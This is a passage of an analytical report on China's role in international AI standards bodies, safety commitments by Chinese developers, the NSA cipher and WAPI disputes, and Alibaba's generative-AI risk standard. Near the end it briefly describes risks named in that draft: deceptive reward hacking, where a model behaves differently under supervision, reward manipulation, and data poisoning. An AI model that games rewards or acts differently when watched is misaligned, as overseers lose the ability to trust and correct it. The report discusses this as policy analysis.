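Foreign experts also doubt the quality of Chinese work. Some complained, to CIRA or in the sources it used, about large numbers of proposals that solved no real problem and often weren't technical. These complaints concerned international bodies in general, and CIRA linked the volume of proposals mainly to ITU. It also found that most people in the field thought the rules of ISO and IEC were strong enough to stop any one country from dominating. In 2022 it concluded that China was not particularly influential in ISO's work on AI. That conclusion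 needs some revision after five more published documents and a second convenor, but CIRA was writing for an American government worried about Chinese influence, which makes its modest estimate of that influence more credible.

A direct test of influence would compare what Chinese members asked for with what the final standards contain. Outsiders can't easily do this because ISO doesn't publish a standard's drafting history or a record of who voted for it.

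### Are the Chinese-led standards used abroad?

The best example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, which describes how organisations should manage the quality of the data they use to train and evaluate models. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, told People's Daily that EU bodies had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. 第一财经's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) reported a slightly broader claim by China's National Data Administration, that the standard had become such a reference in more than 30 European countries.

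CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025) confirms the adoption, recording that CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text as a European standard on 18 May 2025. CEN's rules oblige its members to give a European standard national status without changing it, so one decision by CEN explains the number of countries. Canada had already adopted the same text in March, according to the Canadian standards organisation CSA (2025).

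Its role in legal compliance is less certain. Its entry in the catalogue of Estonia's national standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, so it shows no link to the AI Act. Another European standard could still refer to this one, or an auditor could use it as guidance. But "important reference for compliance" suggests a firmer legal position than the entry supports.

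Adoption also doesn't show that companies use a standard, because a national body can publish an ISO text at little cost and no company has to buy it. Despite its title, the People's Daily article names no foreign company that works to a Chinese-led standard. Its other evidence is that American industry, among others, responded to the proposal on smart warehousing. Sun Wei acknowledged in the same article that Chinese companies still have trouble with certification and trade abroad because rules differ between countries. Leading 78 projects hasn't removed that problem, though some of the standards are too new to have had much effect.

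China is also spreading its national standards directly. It has published foreign-language versions of 15 of them, including some in Khmer and Lao, on subjects such as large models and server performance. It has started joint standardisation projects with Cambodia and Laos, and a working group with Russia is studying how to test the abilities of large models. Through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional grouping that includes Russia and several Central Asian states, China has put AI into a plan for cooperation on standards in 2026 and 2027. These arrangements don't require a vote in SC 42, so they could bring a Chinese method into some foreign markets even if European and American members rejected it. This makes the agencies less dependent on SC 42.

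### ITU-T: more proposals than anyone else

Chinese participants are much stronger in ITU-T. CIRA found from archived membership lists that the number of Chinese members in ITU as a whole rose from 16 in December 2012 to 106 in July 2022, when the United States had 118. In ITU-T itself, China already led by 95 members to 83. Much of the recent growth came from universities and associate members, who pay lower fees and have somewhat less autonomy.

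Chinese members sponsored or co-sponsored 53 per cent of the submissions to ITU-T's study groups in 2021, up from 29 per cent in 2012. The American share stayed at around 10 per cent. A submission can be anything from a complete draft to a correction or a comment, so these shares don't measure how much of the final text each country's members contributed. CIRA also looked at which members supported the 2,766 work items under way between 2017 and 2022. About two-thirds of the items had no named supporter. Chinese companies and agencies supported more than 65 per cent of the rest. Huawei led with 274 items, followed by China Unicom with 248.

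The pattern was similar for AI, except in some of the temporary focus groups that do preparatory work for standards. Nineteen of the 28 AI work items in the 2017–2020 period had a Chinese editor or supporter. In the following period, 11 of 19 had a Chinese editor. One of those editors was drafting the roadmap meant to identify gaps for future AI standards. A roadmap contains no requirements, but it can determine which proposals look necessary a few years later.

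The best-known case is from 2019, when South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* summarised a Financial Times investigation based on leaked ITU documents. The telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state operator China Telecom were among those proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. According to the article, developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy more often than others do. A camera maker could therefore help write specifications that another country's government might later use when buying cameras.

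The leak showed drafts at the proposal stage, and outsiders can't easily trace them to finished Recommendations. ITU restricts working documents to its members and removes the names of editors and supporters from the texts it publishes. ITU-T probably didn't vote the drafts down, since only two of the 2,766 items that CIRA examined ended with the status "not approved", and neither had a Chinese sponsor. But study groups also discontinue work, carry it over or rewrite it before approval, and any of these could have happened here. The case is good evidence that the companies had access to drafting, but weak evidence that they got the standards they wanted.

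Chinese companies still hold important posts. ITU's *SG21* lists Noah Luo of Huawei as chair of study group 21, which handles multimedia, until 2028. In the group it replaced, two Chinese rapporteurs coordinated drafting for the question on AI in multimedia, and all the AI work items came from China. A China Telecom engineer co-chairs one of study group 21's four working parties. CAICT, the institute behind the Chinese safety commitments, and the industry ministry MIIT each have a vice-chair in another. CAICT's vice-chair, Wei Kai, also led a 2025 report on global AI standards for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

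China is less prominent in study group 13, which works on future networks and covers machine learning. ITU's *SG13* lists a Japanese chair and 13 vice-chairs, including one from China Telecom who also chairs a working party. China Mobile and CAICT have vice-chairs in two other working parties. An Indian official chairs study group 11, on protocols, and CAICT has a place on its management team, according to ITU's *SG11*. Vice-chairs carry less weight than their number suggests, since CIRA found that ITU-T has enough of these posts for almost any country that wants one.

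The ITU's list of candidates shows that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) nominated Luo and the candidates from China Unicom and China Telecom. Company engineers evidently rely on the state for senior posts at the ITU too.

At their conference in Doha in November 2026, ITU's member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American secretary-general, with 164 of 173 votes. They also returned China to the council, which oversees the union between conferences, and made AI standards a priority. A secretary-general has little say over the wording of a technical Recommendation, and Houlin Zhao of China held the post for the eight years before Bogdan-Martin, so neither country depends on the post for influence in the study groups. The new priority may matter more. If ITU-T takes on more AI work, the members with the most engineers and drafts ready will probably supply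 much of it, and many of those members are now Chinese.

This strength has limited value for an inducement aimed at frontier developers, because telecoms operators and equipment makers hold most of the Chinese posts and ITU-T's AI work is mainly about networks, multimedia and particular applications.

### IEEE SA: companies without a national count

China's official total leaves out IEEE SA, although Chinese companies have led AI projects there. Qiang Yang of the online bank WeBank chaired the working group behind IEEE's guide to federated machine learning, a way of training a shared model without pooling the underlying data. IEEE approved the guide in 2020. WeBank had built its own federated learning software, so the project brought the company the sort of benefit that Inspur later sought from China's agent protocols.

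One project isn't enough to estimate the Chinese share of IEEE's AI work, but it does show that a company can lead an international standard without becoming one of SAC's chosen experts. A success in IEEE SA would presumably be worth less, though, to an agency that has to report posts and projects in ISO and IEC.

### What is left to offer

China gained its experts, projects and posts under the ordinary rules of these bodies, which include no test of a developer's safety practice. An offer of influence in return for a safety commitment would therefore have to go beyond what China already has, which is a vote, a large group of experts, two of SC 42's five convenors and at least 11 of its documents.

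China could still gain more influence. It holds neither the chair nor the secretariat of SC 42, and it leads none of the management and auditing standards that customers can write into contracts. Its proposals would also be more valuable if foreign members trusted them. But the most valuable gains are limited in number. A third convenorship, for example, would put Chinese experts in charge of most of SC 42's working groups, and other members might resist that whatever Chinese developers promised about their models. They could more easily help with individual proposals, though China has been getting projects approved without that help.

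Chinese companies differ widely in how much influence they already have. In 2022 the speech company iFlytek was developing all of SC 42's projects that had only Chinese editors. Alibaba Cloud has since contributed to the guidance on generative AI, and Huawei has its chair in ITU-T. These companies know what such work is worth, but they already have much of what an inducement would offer. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot hold none of these posts, so in principle they have far more to gain. But they would first need a reason to want such posts, and SAC or MIIT would then have to put their engineers forward ahead of people from companies that have done this work for years.

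## Have safety commitments given Chinese developers more credibility or voice?

Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the Seoul commitments, but neither has a known post or project in SC 42, ITU-T or IEEE SA. Alibaba and Huawei are well established in standards work and have not signed. There is also no known case of a foreign delegate backing a Chinese draft or candidate because a company had made a safety promise. Such cases would be hard to spot, since delegates rarely explain their votes in public and the first Chinese company signed only in May 2024. Two older disputes over encryption offer better evidence of whether trust affects votes.

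### How a promise could turn into a vote

In theory, a Chinese developer would gain credibility by signing a safety commitment and showing foreign experts that it keeps it. Those experts would then read its drafts with less suspicion, or feel more comfortable with one of its engineers as convenor. Some countries might then vote yes where they would otherwise have abstained, or promise an expert to a Chinese project.

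A company's credibility depends mostly on what it does after signing a safety commitment. Signing requires almost nothing of a company, and a careless one can do it as easily as a careful one. Experts learn something about how careful a company is only when it does what a careless one would avoid, such as publishing the results of tests its model failed.

The experts would also have to judge the company's committee work by what they know about its models. That is reasonable for a draft on red teaming, since a company that tests its own models badly will probably write a bad test for everyone else's. A safety record matters much less for a draft on how to describe a machine learning model. Most Chinese-led documents in SC 42 are of that kind, so a good record would be relevant to only a small part of China's work there.

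Developers have more difficulty turning trust into votes in ISO and IEC than elsewhere, because delegates vote on a proposal from China rather than from a company such as Zhipu. Delegates can usually find out who employs the proposed project leader, but that company's good record would have to outweigh their opinion of the Chinese delegation as a whole.

Safety work could also give a developer influence in a standards body even if other members don't trust the company. A developer that takes its commitment seriously has to build and run tests and find out which ones give misleading results. Its engineers can then write a better first draft of a standard than people who have never tested a frontier model, and other members can judge that draft on its merits.

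The nearest Chinese example in frontier safety comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in July 2025 the laboratory and its partner Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so foreign experts would find some of its methods familiar. SC 42's red-teaming project would be an obvious place to use this experience, though China doesn't lead it.

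The two explanations lead to different predictions. If trust matters, signatories that keep their promises should find more support even for ordinary drafts. If expertise matters, the companies with the most testing experience should do better whether or not they have signed anything.

### The NSA's ciphers in the security committee

The clearest case of votes lost to distrust in ISO/IEC involves an American agency. In 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and designs codes, published two ciphers called Simon and Speck for small, cheap devices. The next year SC 27, the security committee that, like SC 42, is part of JTC 1, began considering them for an international encryption standard for such devices.

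By then Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked internal documents showing that the agency had plotted to manipulate standards. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a budget request for money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Reuters interviewed a dozen current and former delegates for *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down*. Some delegates had come to suspect the American delegation's motives because it included a handful of NSA officials, even though ANSI controlled it.

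Some countries disagreed with their allies when the working group on cryptography asked for views. Russia and the United States supported the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected.

The project reached the committee stage in late 2016 and went through three ballots. In the first, 15 countries voted yes, eight voted no and 26 abstained, so the yes votes were 65 per cent of those cast, just short of the required two-thirds. The second ballot, at 15 to seven, met the threshold, but the opposing countries still objected, so the working group held a third, which ended 14 to eight. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation.

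Some objections did not depend on who had designed the ciphers. Ciphers of this type scramble data in repeated rounds, and designers include more rounds than known attacks can break, as a safety margin. The NSA put the margin at over 25 per cent for every version. Experts using the agency's own figures calculated between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent for all but the smallest version of Simon, and no more than 18.2 per cent for any version of Speck. The NSA replied that they had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, which it then revised in Simon's favour. Several countries also objected to the versions that process data in small blocks, because small blocks allow certain attacks whatever the cipher. The NSA eventually dropped those versions.

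The NSA's refusal to explain itself was a bigger obstacle. Designers normally publish a rationale that sets out which attacks they tried and why they chose each setting. The agency did not publish one until 2017, and that document relied largely on outside researchers' analysis. That October, NSA representatives declined to tell experts whether the agency had known of all the published attacks when it released the ciphers, or whether it knew of any others.

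The procedure made matters worse because the NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers were also editing the draft, so they decided how to respond to criticism of their own work. In 2016 they responded to doubts about security by saying that the decision to include the ciphers had already been made.

In its official statement, the working group said it cancelled the project because it did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and the designers had refused to say more. It added that it was not judging the quality of the ciphers or the designers' work. The statement does not mention distrust, but delegates had expressed it openly in written comments and in emails that Reuters saw.

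The objectors most likely demanded more evidence because they distrusted the NSA, then stayed opposed because it did not explain its design. Distrust probably did not decide the result by itself, since any designer who withheld a rationale would have met resistance. But experts would hardly have asked most designers whether they were hiding an attack. No one had shown that the NSA was hiding one, and Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that the ciphers contained a back door. The ballots were so close that one or two countries were enough to change the outcome.

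More than half of the 49 national bodies in the first ballot took no position, which left the decision to the countries that had cryptographers. Many national bodies lack the specialists to assess every proposal, so they abstain or approve by default. Most of SC 42's members probably lack specialists in frontier AI and would not know whether Zhipu had kept its promises. To help Zhipu, a reputation for safety would have to reach the few delegations that examine frontier AI proposals closely.

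Within months, another committee, SC 31, which deals with automatic identification, adopted the same ciphers for the kind of radio-frequency tags that shops and warehouses attach to goods. ISO/IEC published the Simon standard on 18 October 2018 (ISO/IEC, 2018) and the Speck standard on 6 November. Both were still active in March 2026, when ISO/IEC issued a new edition of the Simon standard (ISO/IEC, 2026) and replaced the first edition of the Speck standard.

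SC 31 may have had fewer cryptographers, or its members may have worried less because the two documents belong to a series from which tag makers can choose. Either way, an agency's poor reputation in one committee did not keep its work out of another. Similarly, the respect a developer earned among safety researchers could count for little in a committee on networks.

### China's wireless security standard

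China lost a more lopsided vote in 2006 on its proposal for WAPI, a security system for wireless networks that had been a Chinese national standard since 2003. The government had planned to require WAPI in wireless devices sold in China, which would have forced foreign manufacturers to work with one of the few Chinese companies with access to the full technology. It postponed the plan indefinitely after American protests.

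In October 2005 China submitted WAPI to ISO/IEC for a fast-track ballot, in which countries vote on a finished text without the usual drafting stages. IEEE's rival text, 802.11i, went to ballot at the same time. *Approved Minutes of the IEEE P802.11 Full Working Group* (Godfrey, 2006) records eight votes for WAPI and 17 against, with five abstentions, and 24 votes for 802.11i and three against, with four abstentions. InformationWeek reported support of 22 per cent for WAPI and 86 per cent for 802.11i. WAPI's eight votes were 32 per cent of those cast, so the 22 per cent figure probably covers only participating members.

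According to InformationWeek, some national bodies wrote that WAPI had been developed through a relatively closed process, that it did not work with existing equipment, and that China had not disclosed some of its security algorithms. The complaint about the closed process is partly about trust, but the other two would have applied to any proposer.

Several of the arguments came from a party with an interest in the outcome. IEEE's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) gave national bodies ready-made objections to attach to a vote against WAPI. Its main security argument was that WAPI referred to a secret cipher, SMS4, so outsiders could not check how secure the system was. Manufacturers also could not be sure their products would work together without a disclosed cipher that everyone had to support.

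The other objections were about engineering and procedure. WAPI would have removed an old security method from the existing standard, and IEEE calculated that over 200 million devices would then no longer conform. IEEE also argued that WAPI was too immature for the fast track, because China had changed the text as late as August 2005 and IEEE had compiled more than 50 pages of comments on it. Parts of the proposal, such as a new format for digital certificates, belonged to other committees. ISO/IEC could hardly approve both texts, because they would have amended the same standard in contradictory ways.

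*ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused* reports that China's standards group blamed the result on "dirty tricks" and misinformation by IEEE, and said it would seek redress from ISO and IEC. Some national bodies also remarked on the intense lobbying. But the appeals failed, and ISO/IEC deleted the project in April 2007.

Little in the reported comments suggests that members thought China was acting in bad faith. Many wanted to combine the two systems, and New Zealand's national body thought that parts of WAPI could be valuable additions to later standards. The NSA faced far more suspicion. WAPI would probably have lost even if everyone had trusted its proposer, because it had an unusually strong competitor. By IEEE's count, more than 275,000 new 802.11i devices were going into use every day.

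China's second attempt to standardise WAPI gives some idea of how much disclosure helps. China had declassified SMS4 in January 2006, late in the first ballot, which removed one of the main technical objections. It did much better when it submitted WAPI again in October 2009. In January 2010 a majority voted in favour, with the United States and the United Kingdom as the main opponents, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

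However, the two ballots were on different questions. In 2010 members voted on whether to start a project on an alternative security method, which is a much smaller step than adopting a finished text. IEEE objected again, members could not agree on how to address the criticisms, and China withdrew the proposal in 2011.

In both disputes, proposers withheld technical information that the voters wanted. Neither shows a country gaining votes because others thought well of its companies. The closest evidence is the support for 802.11i, which IEEE had developed in an open process, but its market dominance explains that support at least as well.

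Credibility would therefore help a Chinese AI developer most by removing reasons to vote against its proposals. It would matter most for a draft on safety testing, where members might suspect the proposer of designing a test that its own models could easily pass. The NSA's considerable expertise did little for its proposal while it withheld its analysis. The company would have to publish its method and answer criticism of it, and signing a safety commitment does neither. Some tests for dangerous abilities are themselves risky to publish in full, so even an honest developer might have to withhold some of its evidence.

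The NSA case also suggests that suspicion spreads more easily than trust. A handful of officials were enough to make delegates doubt the American delegation. One reckless Chinese company might well make delegates think less of other Chinese proposals, but one careful company probably couldn't make them trust everything SAC proposed.

### Which Chinese companies have signed?

The UK government announced the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. According to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, this was not necessarily for lack of interest, as the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety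 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) still listed the same 20 companies in June 2026, three of them Chinese.

Singer counts 16 of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments as new to such promises. The exception is Zhipu, which had also signed an earlier set. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the Chinese commitments. In July 2025 a new network of Chinese safety institutions held a second round with a slightly expanded text, but DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers.

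The table compares these signatures with the standards work described so far. "Unconfirmed" means the company may or may not be among the 17.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | Known standards posts and projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | May 2024 | December 2024 | None |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | Unconfirmed | Local group in Shanghai, 2023 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | Unconfirmed | None |
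| DeepSeek | Not signed | December 2024 | None |
| Alibaba | Not signed | December 2024 | SC 42 project on generative AI risks, put to ballot October 2024; seat on MIIT's AI committee, late 2024 |
| Tencent | Not signed | December 2024 | Seat on MIIT's AI committee, late 2024 |
| Huawei | Not signed | Unconfirmed | Led SC 42's big data vocabulary; seat on MIIT's AI committee, late 2024; chairs ITU-T study group 21 until 2028 |
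| Baidu | Not signed | Unconfirmed | Seat on MIIT's AI committee, late 2024 |
| iFlytek | Not signed | Unconfirmed | SC 42 projects under way in 2022 |
| WeBank | Not signed | Unconfirmed | Chaired IEEE working group whose guide IEEE approved in 2020 |

No company in the table has both signed the Seoul commitments and obtained a known international post or project. The three signatories are young model developers, while most of the others are large businesses, so this doesn't mean that signing harms a company's chances.

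A company's size and business explain the results for both documents better than signing does. Alibaba and Tencent signed the Chinese commitments and have seats on MIIT's committee, but they got those seats at about the same time as they signed. Huawei and Baidu, whose signatures are unconfirmed, got seats then too. DeepSeek and Zhipu also signed, and neither has a known seat. If signing brought a company influence, signatories of both documents should have gained some.

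Companies may also have signed the Chinese commitments to stay close to their regulator, regardless of what foreign delegates thought. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT, the institute behind the alliance, could in principle favour signatories for roles in ITU-T or on MIIT's committee, but there is no sign so far that it has.

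### What came before the signatures

Much of China's influence, including WeBank's guide, iFlytek's projects and the first of China's two SC 42 convenorships, predates all of these commitments.

Alibaba's project is the most informative case because it concerns safety. SC 42's members voted on the proposal in October 2024, two months before Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments, and Alibaba has never joined the Seoul list, so the members could not have been rewarding a signature. Alibaba's practical experience may have helped the proposal, which would fit the argument from expertise. But the company could have gained that experience by running a cloud business and complying with Chinese regulations, neither of which required a voluntary commitment.

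China acquired its second convenorship in the same period as most of the signatures on the safety commitments, which fits the theory that the commitments brought credibility. But nothing connects the post to a signatory or to safety work, and the number of Chinese-led projects under way in SC 42 does not seem to have grown. That number should have begun to rise if the commitments had made members noticeably more willing to support Chinese proposals.

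Two years is a short time in standards work. A company that signed a safety commitment in early 2025 might need a year to build a record, another to persuade SAC to back a proposal, and up to three more to finish the standard. New proposals and nominations would show an effect sooner than published documents, but not why members supported them. The reasons for the Simon, Speck and WAPI results are known largely because participants and reporters disclosed them.

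With only three Seoul signatories, a statistical comparison would be of very little use. Interviews with delegates from the dozen or so countries that do most of SC 42's technical work would be more useful. Researchers could ask whether delegates know which Chinese companies have signed, and whether they have ever taken that into account. If most had never heard of the commitments, any credibility gained by signing could hardly have affected their votes.

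### Have the signatories kept their promises?

The Seoul signatories promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu had signed almost nine months before the summit, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before it and had little chance of meeting the original deadline.

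The companies may have done more since. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes a general move from voluntary promises towards specific requirements in how companies develop and release models. Its examples of developers' safety frameworks come from Google and IBM. From Chinese developers, it cites white papers and research on security and ethics by Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, none of which has signed the Seoul commitments. These are only examples, so Zhipu or MiniMax could have a framework that the report doesn't mention.

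This makes the absence of any reward weaker evidence against the credibility theory. Under that theory, a company gains trust by keeping its word, and the Chinese signatories had not kept theirs when AI Frontiers checked. A foreign expert who looked would have found a reason to doubt them, so the theory may be right but untested.

The commitments would also be more credible if somebody checked compliance and reported the results to the people who vote on standards. The network that held the second round in 2025 had no dedicated staff or budget, and AI Frontiers describes it mainly as a platform for international engagement. SC 42's experts would have had to study each company's publications themselves, including some in Chinese. They might do that when a company's engineer drafts a text on dangerous capabilities, but probably not for the many other Chinese engineers they deal with.

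Breaking a safety commitment might hurt a developer's credibility more than never making one. Outsiders knew little about Zhipu's safety practice before it signed, but now they can compare its conduct with a public deadline. Several Western signatories have also fallen short, though, so delegates may not single out the Chinese companies.

### When standards membership counts as evidence of safety

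Participation in standards work can also lend credibility to a country's claims about safety. The World Internet Conference report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six areas. The researchers answered a set of yes-or-no questions for each indicator. Whether a country is a participating member of SC 42 appears twice, under standard-setting and under international cooperation.

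Participating membership in SC 42 carries particular weight under standard-setting, where countries receive one of five grades, from S (highest) to D (lowest). A country that has published national AI standards, updates them, runs a certification scheme and has a public plan for future work gets an S if it is a participating member, but no higher than a B if it isn't. This difference affects the report's charts, which count grades S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and leave out B.

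Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't combine the grades into a total or rank the countries, and they warn against treating the sample as a judgement on any country's capacity. The test also doesn't measure how much influence a member has, so China gets the same result for leading 11 documents as another country gets for voting on them. The test credits countries, so no developer's standing depends on it.

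Membership is a sensible measure of a country's capacity to write standards. It is much weaker evidence of safety, since membership doesn't require any of the country's companies to test a model. The report covers actual safety testing under separate indicators, so a ministry or company that quotes only the standards grade could easily make the country's developers look better than they deserve.

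Chinese organisations have some stake in that impression. The report's contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, as well as the British Standards Institution and several foreign universities. Nothing suggests that the companies asked for the indicator, and a separate writing group prepared the text. But many of the Chinese organisations most involved in standards also take part in discussing what counts as good governance.

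If foreign governments and customers came to accept standards work as a sign of responsible conduct, it could start to replace safety commitments. A developer that could point to its engineers in SC 42 as proof that it took safety seriously would have less reason to publish the framework it had promised.

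## What happened when a Chinese company led an AI safety standard?

An Alibaba employee leads SC 42's project to write ISO/IEC TS 25568, a document on the risks of generative AI. Members voted to start the project, and a draft went to the whole committee in May 2026. The project is a good test of whether leading a safety standard commits the leader to anything.

### How a Chinese proposal became SC 42's own

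SC 42 put the proposal to its members on 29 October 2024. The ballot form, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names Qing An of Alibaba as project leader and places the work in working group 3, which deals with trustworthiness. It lists SC 42 itself as the proposer, with a contact at ANSI, the committee's secretariat.

The formal proposal had started with China. SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a version of the form dated 8 April, lists SAC as the proposer and names the same project leader. In June a planning group in working group 3, which has an Irish convenor, revised the outline of the text. Experts from other countries probably had some chance to comment on the project before the vote.

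The forms don't explain why the proposer changed, but the change may have helped. A country wary of China's delegation could vote more comfortably for a committee proposal with a Chinese leader than for a proposal from SAC. The project's number also changed. ISO/IEC registered it as 25471 on 6 October, three weeks before the ballot opened under its present number.

Voting ended on 22 January 2025, so some members may have voted after Alibaba signed the Chinese commitments in December. But SAC had nominated Alibaba's engineer eight months before the company signed.

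According to the German standards body DIN, the project began on 12 February 2025. SAC had planned to finish in 24 months, with a committee draft on 20 August 2025 and publication on 20 January 2027. ISO/IEC didn't open the committee-draft ballot until 8 May 2026, more than eight months late, and ISO still listed the project at that stage in June. If the remaining steps take as long as SAC allowed for them, ISO/IEC will publish the standard in about October 2027. The delay could reflect disagreement, but the working group also had a lot left to write.

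### What the drafters set out to do

SAC argued for the project on the grounds that existing standards were too general. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process for managing AI risk but doesn't list the objectives and sources of risk particular to generative AI. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 aren't specific to generative AI either. SAC also argued that no standard settled who should deal with each risk, so a company might be responsible for a problem at a stage where it could do nothing about it.

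Other projects already covered much of the subject. The form discusses 16 existing or planned documents and leaves security threats, privacy and ethics largely to three that were still in development. That left TS 25568 with three main tasks: analyzing more closely how likely and how serious each risk is, setting out controls, and dividing responsibility.

The outline that ISO circulated with the form starts with eight objectives, such as fairness, accuracy and resistance to attack. It then lists what can go wrong at each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and who should deal with it.

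| Stage | Sources of risk | Who should deal with them |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Aims that conflict with law or ethics; badly divided responsibility | Everyone involved |
| Design and development | Training data, learning algorithm, data labelling, training on human feedback | Data providers; developers of foundation and fine-tuned models |
| Verification and validation | Test data; the way tests are run | Developers, evaluators, auditors |
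| Deployment | Insecure surroundings, unprotected or vulnerable models | Providers, developers, system integrators |
| Operation: inputs | What users type; material from plug-ins and knowledge bases | Providers, data providers, customers |
| Operation: outputs | Generated content, malicious use, lack of transparency | Providers, regulators |
| Continuous validation | Data poisoning | Data providers, providers |
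| Re-evaluation | Poor risk evaluation or treatment | Developers, evaluators, auditors |
| Retirement | Incomplete disposal of data or models | Providers, developers, system integrators |

The most contestable part of the outline is its division of responsibility for malicious use. If somebody uses a model to write malware, the outline makes the provider and the regulators responsible, but not the company that trained the model. The drafters reasoned that malicious users are hard to manage from within a model, but that the platform or service giving them access can manage them. They also thought it unreasonable to hold any single party accountable for what such users do.

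This makes some sense for a model that people use through a website, because the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts. It works badly for a model that anyone can download, since there may be no provider between the user and the model. The developer is then the last party that can do much, by testing the model for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release it. Alibaba offers many of its Qwen models for download, so the division would suit the company, though there is no evidence that Alibaba drafted it for that reason.

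The outline's only statement about test data and the way tests are run is that the risk is the same as in conventional AI. That is hard to accept for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list everything users will ask it to do and so can't test every use in advance.

One accuracy objective is that generated content should "align with mainstream social values". The phrase resembles language in Chinese content rules, and other members may have objected to it. The fairness objective in the same outline favours content that reflects the various preferences in society. The drafters would have had to reconcile the two, because values that are mainstream in one member country may be contested in another.

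### CBRN knowledge, malware and loss of control

The proposal names two severe dangers: malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge. SAC gave them as examples of how easy access to knowledge could let malicious users cause harm without specialised training. It added that the same access makes research more productive.

One of the outline's eight objectives is that knowledge produced by AI should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment. The drafters described this objective as new and said conventional AI hadn't needed it. Under it they listed two risks, easier access to CBRN information and help with hacking, malware and phishing. They noted that generative AI could already find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

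Another objective is to avoid uncontrollable autonomy in models, of which the outline gives two examples. In deceptive reward hacking, a model learns to behave differently when people are supervising it, because this earns higher scores in training. In auto-induced distributional shift, a model changes the data it will later receive. A recommendation system might do this by gradually making its users' tastes easier to predict. The outline also lists training on human feedback as a new source of risk, because a model could learn to manipulate the rewards.

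These are central concerns in frontier AI safety, and the drafters deserve credit for putting them before an international committee in 2024. But the wording would have been very hard to apply. One sentence reads "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability", which places the duty on a model's output instead of on a company. Even if the drafters had corrected that, an auditor would have had almost no way to tell whether a company had "fully considered" a danger.

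The outline also doesn't prioritize the risks. It puts CBRN information under the same objective as obscene content and "value lock-in", the danger that AI will fix today's values in place. The analysis of consequences and likelihood was supposed to separate grave risks from minor ones, but in 2024 it had only headings. The sections on treating risks and on controls were empty too. A developer could learn from the outline that CBRN knowledge was a concern, but not which test to run or what result should stop a release.

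The working group has presumably filled in these sections since, because a draft without them would have been little use to the committee. No later draft appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the text still includes CBRN knowledge and uncontrollable autonomy, or whether it now has usable controls for them. The official scope in May 2026 was the same as in the proposal, but it doesn't mention any particular danger, so members could have removed CBRN knowledge without changing it.

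China's market regulator drew attention to other risks when it presented the project on 24 November 2026. Xinhua reported that the standard responded to deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which attackers corrupt what a model learns. Both risks fit the outline. The next day, Global Times (2026) published a commentary by the head of a centre for cyberspace governance at Fudan University, *生成式AI风险治理有了“中国方案”* ("Governing generative AI risk now has a 'Chinese plan'"). Its examples were faked voices, forged videos and records of where content came from, and it did not mention weapons or loss of control.

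The regulator may have picked examples that the public would recognise. Chinese standards bodies do address more serious subjects at home. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity committee TC260, includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles. In the preface, the committee urges vigilance about whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond human prediction and control. TC260 has issued three editions of the framework since 2024, while SC 42 has yet to publish TS 25568.

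### Is it the world's first?

According to the state broadcaster CCTV, the regulator said China and several other countries were jointly drafting the first international standard *proposal* aimed at governing generative AI. Proposals do not always become standards, and Global Times acknowledged that this one still had to go through review.

Other organisations had already published standards on generative AI. South China Morning Post's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* reported on two from the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit, and called them the first global ones. Researchers from Nvidia and elsewhere wrote the one on security testing of generative AI applications. Employees of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, wrote the other, on security testing of large language models. TechNode's *Ant, Baidu and Tencent partner with US AI firms* (2024) said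 the United Nations published them, but the academy did, at a side event of a UN conference.

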